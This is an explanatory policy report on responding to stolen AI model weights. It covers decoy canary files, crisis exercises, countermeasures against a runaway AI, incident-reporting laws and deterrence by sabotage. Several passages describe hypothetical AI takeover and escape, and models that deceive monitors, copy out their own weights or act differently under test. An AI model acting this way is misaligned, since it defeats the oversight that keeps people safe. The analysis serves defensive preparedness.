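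The owner gives the decoy a tempting name and leaves it in a private storage area. The alert shows when somebody loaded a file and, because each decoy has its own address, which file it was and therefore which storage area they reached. It may not show where the thief is, because a computer usually sends such lookups through its internet provider or another company's server. Nvidia suggests the added code could also collect details about the machine.

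The decoy file sends its alert when someone loads it, which may be months after it was copied. By then the thief may have taken the real weights as well. The alert reveals the break-in and helps the owner find the weak point, but it doesn't show where the real weights are. An owner could put the same instruction into the real model, but every authorised use would then send a signal too, and staff would have to pick out the suspicious ones.

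A thief may never set off the alarm. The lookup fails on a machine without an internet connection. Since early 2025, PyTorch, a widely used program for building and running models, has also blocked arbitrary code in model files from running by default. Converting the weights to a safer format such as safetensors, which many developers now use, removes the instruction altogether, because such formats store only the numbers and a description of them. A watermark in the weights themselves would remain after the conversion.

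Nvidia says that well-placed canaries cause few false alarms. A curious employee or a security program that opens unknown files to test them could still set one off. An alert is a reason to check the access logs, but it shouldn't by itself shut down a service or lead to an accusation.

The owner can also set its storage system to raise an alert whenever anyone reads a decoy. This works for any file format and warns the owner while the intruder is copying, when there may still be time to protect the real weights. It requires logs that the intruder cannot switch off, and it does not show what happens to the file later.

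Pickle files can run code when they are loaded, and criminals use this feature to spread malicious software. A company that keeps using the format so that its decoys work also exposes its staff to any harmful file that an intruder puts among the real models. Nvidia prefers safer formats and recommends the decoys for organisations that still have to support Pickle.

Some owners might want the code to do more, such as deleting the stolen file or searching the thief's disks. That could break laws against computer intrusion and harm someone other than the thief. For example, Google suspects an espionage group of running models on hijacked servers. If that group loaded a decoy, the code could run on a victim's machine.

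### Locking out the owner

If a key server goes offline, models that are already running continue, but a machine that restarts can't get the key to decrypt its weights. A routine software update changes the hashes in the attestation report, so engineers have to approve the new hashes first or the key server won't release keys to the company's own machines. An attacker who can't steal the weights might still stop the service by attacking the key server.

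The worst accident would be losing the key altogether. If an owner destroyed the last copy after a suspected theft, neither the owner nor the thief could open the file, and the owner would lose a model that may have cost $100 million to train. Owners therefore keep spare copies of their keys, but each spare gives an intruder another chance to find one.

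## Crisis exercises, expert assessments and reporting laws

No government has much experience responding to the theft of a powerful model or to a model spreading out of its developer's control, so researchers have asked officials to act out such emergencies. These exercises can show what experienced people would want to know and which tools they would lack. They are poor evidence of whether a response would work, because the organisers decide what happens next.

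### A runaway model in Washington

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times in 2025 with different groups. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former American officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations. All 50 played the president's senior security advisers in a two-hour meeting set 12 to 18 months in the future.

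In the first half of the exercise, somebody had hacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, which took place a week later, the advisers learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, spread around the world and were taking over factories.

In the first half, the groups' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a runaway AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess could do serious harm.

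An attack with a stolen model could be even more confusing. Investigators might trace the model by its watermark to an American developer, even though the attacker was a foreign government or criminal group that had stolen it.

The participants did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

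Participants also wanted to switch off the riskiest machines without shutting down everything, but they didn't know which machines those were. They doubted that the government could switch them off, and it would need help from the manufacturers, many of them abroad. Some participants thought the off switches would have to be physical because hacked software might ignore a command. Nobody had a plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down.

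Another gap was in the ability to capture a copy of the hostile model and study it quickly, because most people with the skills to do this are employed by private companies. Studying the model would be easier after a theft, since the developer would still have the original and could test it to learn what the stolen copy can do.

RAND deliberately chose an extreme scenario, so the exercise is not evidence of how likely such an attack is. The groups also differed greatly in makeup, since the fourth consisted entirely of current and former officials while the third had only one among its 12 members.

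### Criminal misuse in three European countries

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises about a smaller crisis, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

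In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials' government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. Acting against the company would have meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The government also depended on the company for information about how dangerous the model was.

The second half introduced a competing model that was just as capable, had few safeguards and was available for anyone to download. Until then, the officials could press FlowGPT's developer to restrict access, but that no longer helped because criminals could run the new model themselves. Nobody had stolen the new model, but a leak of FlowGPT's weights would have left the officials in much the same position.

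Participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, since no one had agreed in advance what would count as a national crisis. The national agencies had no overall assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to such attacks, so they could not decide what to protect first. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Participants thought specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations was more useful than a general public warning or silence.

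These problems are easier to fix than the ones in Robot Insurgency, because a government can agree on a threshold for declaring a crisis, or survey its hospitals and power companies, without inventing new technology.

### A stolen model for hire

One scenario in a RAND workshop on AI and hacking involved a European model that thieves stole and sold as a hacking service. The related report, *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), gives officials questions to help them choose among diplomatic, financial, commercial, law-enforcement, intelligence and military measures, and work with companies. It recommends more such exercises, more AI expertise in government, stronger critical infrastructure and careful use of AI in cyber defence.

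Thieves who sell a service that uses a stolen model are easier to investigate than thieves who keep the model to themselves, because an investigator can pose as a customer to test the model and can follow the payments. But the owner, the servers, the sellers and the victims could all be in different countries. Even if the service were closed, the sellers would still have the weights and could reopen elsewhere under another name.

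### Three drastic measures against a model that has spread worldwide

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a far worse case, in which a runaway model has copied itself around the world and threatens humanity. He examines three measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, and finds all three unreliable.

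The first is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates sudden voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, and many devices have some protection against static electricity. Without setting off a weapon, nobody can tell how much equipment would fail.

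A single explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, and Vermeer calculates what it would take to cover a tenth of it:

- 150 million km² × 10% = 15 million km²
- 15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them. They could also wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

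The second measure is to shut down the internet. One way would be to make the largest network companies stop announcing which addresses they can reach, so that other networks can no longer route traffic to those addresses through them. The United States would have to control nearly all of these companies at the same time, and most are probably based abroad.

Another way would be to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 main servers. Nine of the organisations are American and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers this the more practical approach. However, other computers keep temporary copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A capable AI could also store the numerical addresses and do without the names.

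Governments could instead cut the internet's physical connections. More than 1,000 exchange points join networks, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private links would still carry some of it. Any shutdown would also cause great economic harm, and it would only slow the AI's spread. People would then have to remove every copy without using the internet to coordinate.

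The third measure is to use other AI programs. Programs that Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the runaway AI needs. A "hunter/killer" program would search for copies of the runaway AI and delete them. Such programs would have one advantage, because their operators could give them whole data centres while the runaway AI had to steal its computing power.

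These programs would be hard to control. One with enough independence to defeat the runaway AI could become dangerous itself, while one with strict limits might fail to stop it. If the makers built in an off switch, the runaway AI might find and use it. Vermeer considers these programs somewhat more promising than the other two measures, but they are still speculative.

None of the three options suits an ordinary theft. An internet shutdown would hardly affect a thief who runs a stolen model on one disconnected server, and a hunter program could not reach the machine. Even for a runaway AI, Vermeer says governments should prefer local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, when they know where the targets are. His paper omits those measures because it covers only options with worldwide reach.

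### Preparing for a loss of control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers less extreme preparations. It defines "loss of control" as human oversight failing to restrain a general-purpose AI that acts on its own. Governments and developers had not agreed on the warning signs or on when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

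Somani and colleagues first recommend a shared definition of loss of control and common criteria for detecting it. They say developers should write down who must be told about a problem and when, practise the procedure regularly, and prepare ways to contain a model quickly. They advise governments to consider mandatory incident reports, protect employees who raise concerns, and keep better track of computing power. They also recommend stronger protection for model weights.

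The break-in at Hugging Face a year later supports the advice about escalation, because OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after an earlier alert. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of enough resources before anyone notices, and that traditional security software may not stop it.

### Spending on prevention or on response

People who work on these risks disagree about how to divide effort between preventing the theft of model weights and preparing for it. Supporters of prevention point out that no one can recall a stolen copy. Thiergart considers the lost intellectual property the smaller part of the damage. As a warning, she cites a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design despite the company's strong reputation for security.

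Spending on prevention also protects against thieves who would keep their copy private, which is when tracing is least likely to find it. A developer controls its own data centres and staff, but after a theft it depends on hosting companies, foreign police and the thief's mistakes.

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that members of its expert panels considered the theft of model weights a strategic and geopolitical risk. They worried that many AI companies still had security closer to that of a university or start-up, and might not notice an intrusion.

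The argument for preparing a response is that even good security will probably fail somewhere. In its 2024 report on securing weights, RAND did not think developers could yet keep out the most capable states. Suppose five developers each have a 90% chance of resisting such a state for two years, and their chances are independent:

- chance that all five succeed: 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%
- chance of at least one theft: 100% − 59% = 41%

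If each had only a 70% chance of avoiding theft, the chance of at least one theft would be about 83%. Better security would halve the risk in this example, so it is worth paying for. But a 41% chance of losing a leading model is still far too high to go without a plan.

Supporters of response also point out that keeping one model secret does not stop others from soon matching its abilities. IAPS's *After Mythos* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos. Hospitals and power companies will eventually face attackers with such abilities even if nobody steals a model's weights. IAPS recommends combining weight protection with automated defences, more information sharing between companies and government, and more expertise within government.

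*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the most ambitious version of this argument. It argues that if defenders could stop even a superintelligent AI from doing harm, it would matter much less who controlled the model, because the same defences would work against a runaway AI, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. Defences that strong would be very hard to build, as the title acknowledges, though more modest ones would still help against weaker attackers.

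In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster, whatever course AI development takes. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow progress or win a race.

Responses to a model theft differ greatly, although they are usually grouped together in contrast to prevention. Protecting hospitals and power grids is worthwhile whether or not a theft occurs. Preparing to trace a stolen model, for example by planting secret prompts, has a narrower use but is often very cheap. Chip controls cost more, take years and mainly limit large-scale use. A developer with a limited security budget should probably spend most of it on prevention. A government has better reason to spend heavily on protecting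 infrastructure, because its citizens are exposed to every powerful model, not only stolen ones.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists want to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War idea that no country would start a nuclear war if it expected to be destroyed in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

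"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state would see a rival's attempt to dominate through AI as a threat to its survival. The rival might succeed, or it might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Other states could respond by secretly disrupting the training of the rival's model, hacking the data centre or, in the last resort, bombing it. A rival that expects this has a reason not to try.

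In the best case, the threat works without anybody carrying it out. It doesn't depend on trust or a treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues think large AI projects are already vulnerable enough for it to work. To make the arrangement more stable, they recommend clear warnings about which actions would lead to which responses, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities.

Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of IAPS, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states can't see a rival's progress clearly enough or be confident that sabotage would stop it. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable is much less clear. A state that misjudged that point might bomb a data centre and start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining these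 thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

Sabotage is also a poor answer to stolen weights. The threat of it might deter a government from using the weights to start a much larger project, which rivals could find. But it would be hard to threaten a government that ran the stolen model on one server in an unknown building, and the developer could not make the threat itself. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore combine deterrence with a separate policy for keeping AI from terrorists and similar groups. That policy relies on protecting weights, monitoring shipments and knowing where advanced chips are.

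### What developers have to report

Governments can respond to a theft only if someone tells them about it. Two American states have passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents, but neither law requires them to report every theft of model weights.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report "critical safety incidents". These include accessing, changing or copying out a model's weights without authorisation, but only when this "results in death or bodily injury". The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words and threshold.

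If a foreign government copied a leading model but hurt nobody with it, the developer would not have to report the theft under this part of either law. If somebody later died in an attack that used the stolen copy, the duty to report would begin only once the developer connected the death with its model, which it might never do if the thief kept the copy private.

Both laws also cover harm from a "catastrophic risk". This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which the model does something such as helping to make a biological weapon. A fall in the developer's share price does not count towards the $1 billion in New York or, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, in California.

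Each law sets a shorter deadline for emergencies, giving a developer 24 hours to inform a suitable authority, such as the police, if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this rarely helps with stolen weights. The theft becomes a critical safety incident only after somebody has been hurt, so the emergency rule does not cover the threat of a first injury.

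The laws are stricter when a model escapes by itself than when someone steals it. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if no one has been hurt. This does not apply to deception during a test designed to provoke it. A developer could therefore have to report a model that tricked its monitors and copied out its own weights, even though it would not have to report a spy who copied the same file.

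In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it. These companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of model weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved.

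The code does not require death or injury in this example. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, so a company could argue that a theft without such harm falls outside the definition. But because the code explicitly mentions weights, not reporting a theft is much harder to justify in Europe than in California or New York.

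| Rule | Does a theft count if nobody is hurt? | Who receives the report | Normal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Generally no | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | Generally no | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
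| EU code of practice | Apparently yes, if the breach is serious | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days after learning of the model's involvement |

New York's deadline is the shortest, and a developer can't postpone it by waiting to be certain. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. A $1 million penalty is 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run. The penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller developers also have to report.

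These duties fall on the developers of the models. Under the two state laws, a cloud provider or supplier that loses a customer's weights does not have to report the loss unless it also develops such models. The Fireworks breach would probably not have been reportable anyway, because it is not known to have led to any injury.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a much broader rule. Before releasing an advanced model, the developer would write a "national security case" setting out its claims about the model's safety. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. If the developer had claimed that its weights were secure, a theft would count as an incident. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response. A rule this broad might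 produce many reports of minor problems, and the agency would need enough experts to identify the serious ones.

A report to a state does not necessarily warn other developers. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, which protects the company's secrets and avoids revealing a weakness to other intruders. New York's office may pass reports to other government bodies. From 2028 it will also publish an annual summary without names, but another developer using the same vulnerable software might need a warning within hours.
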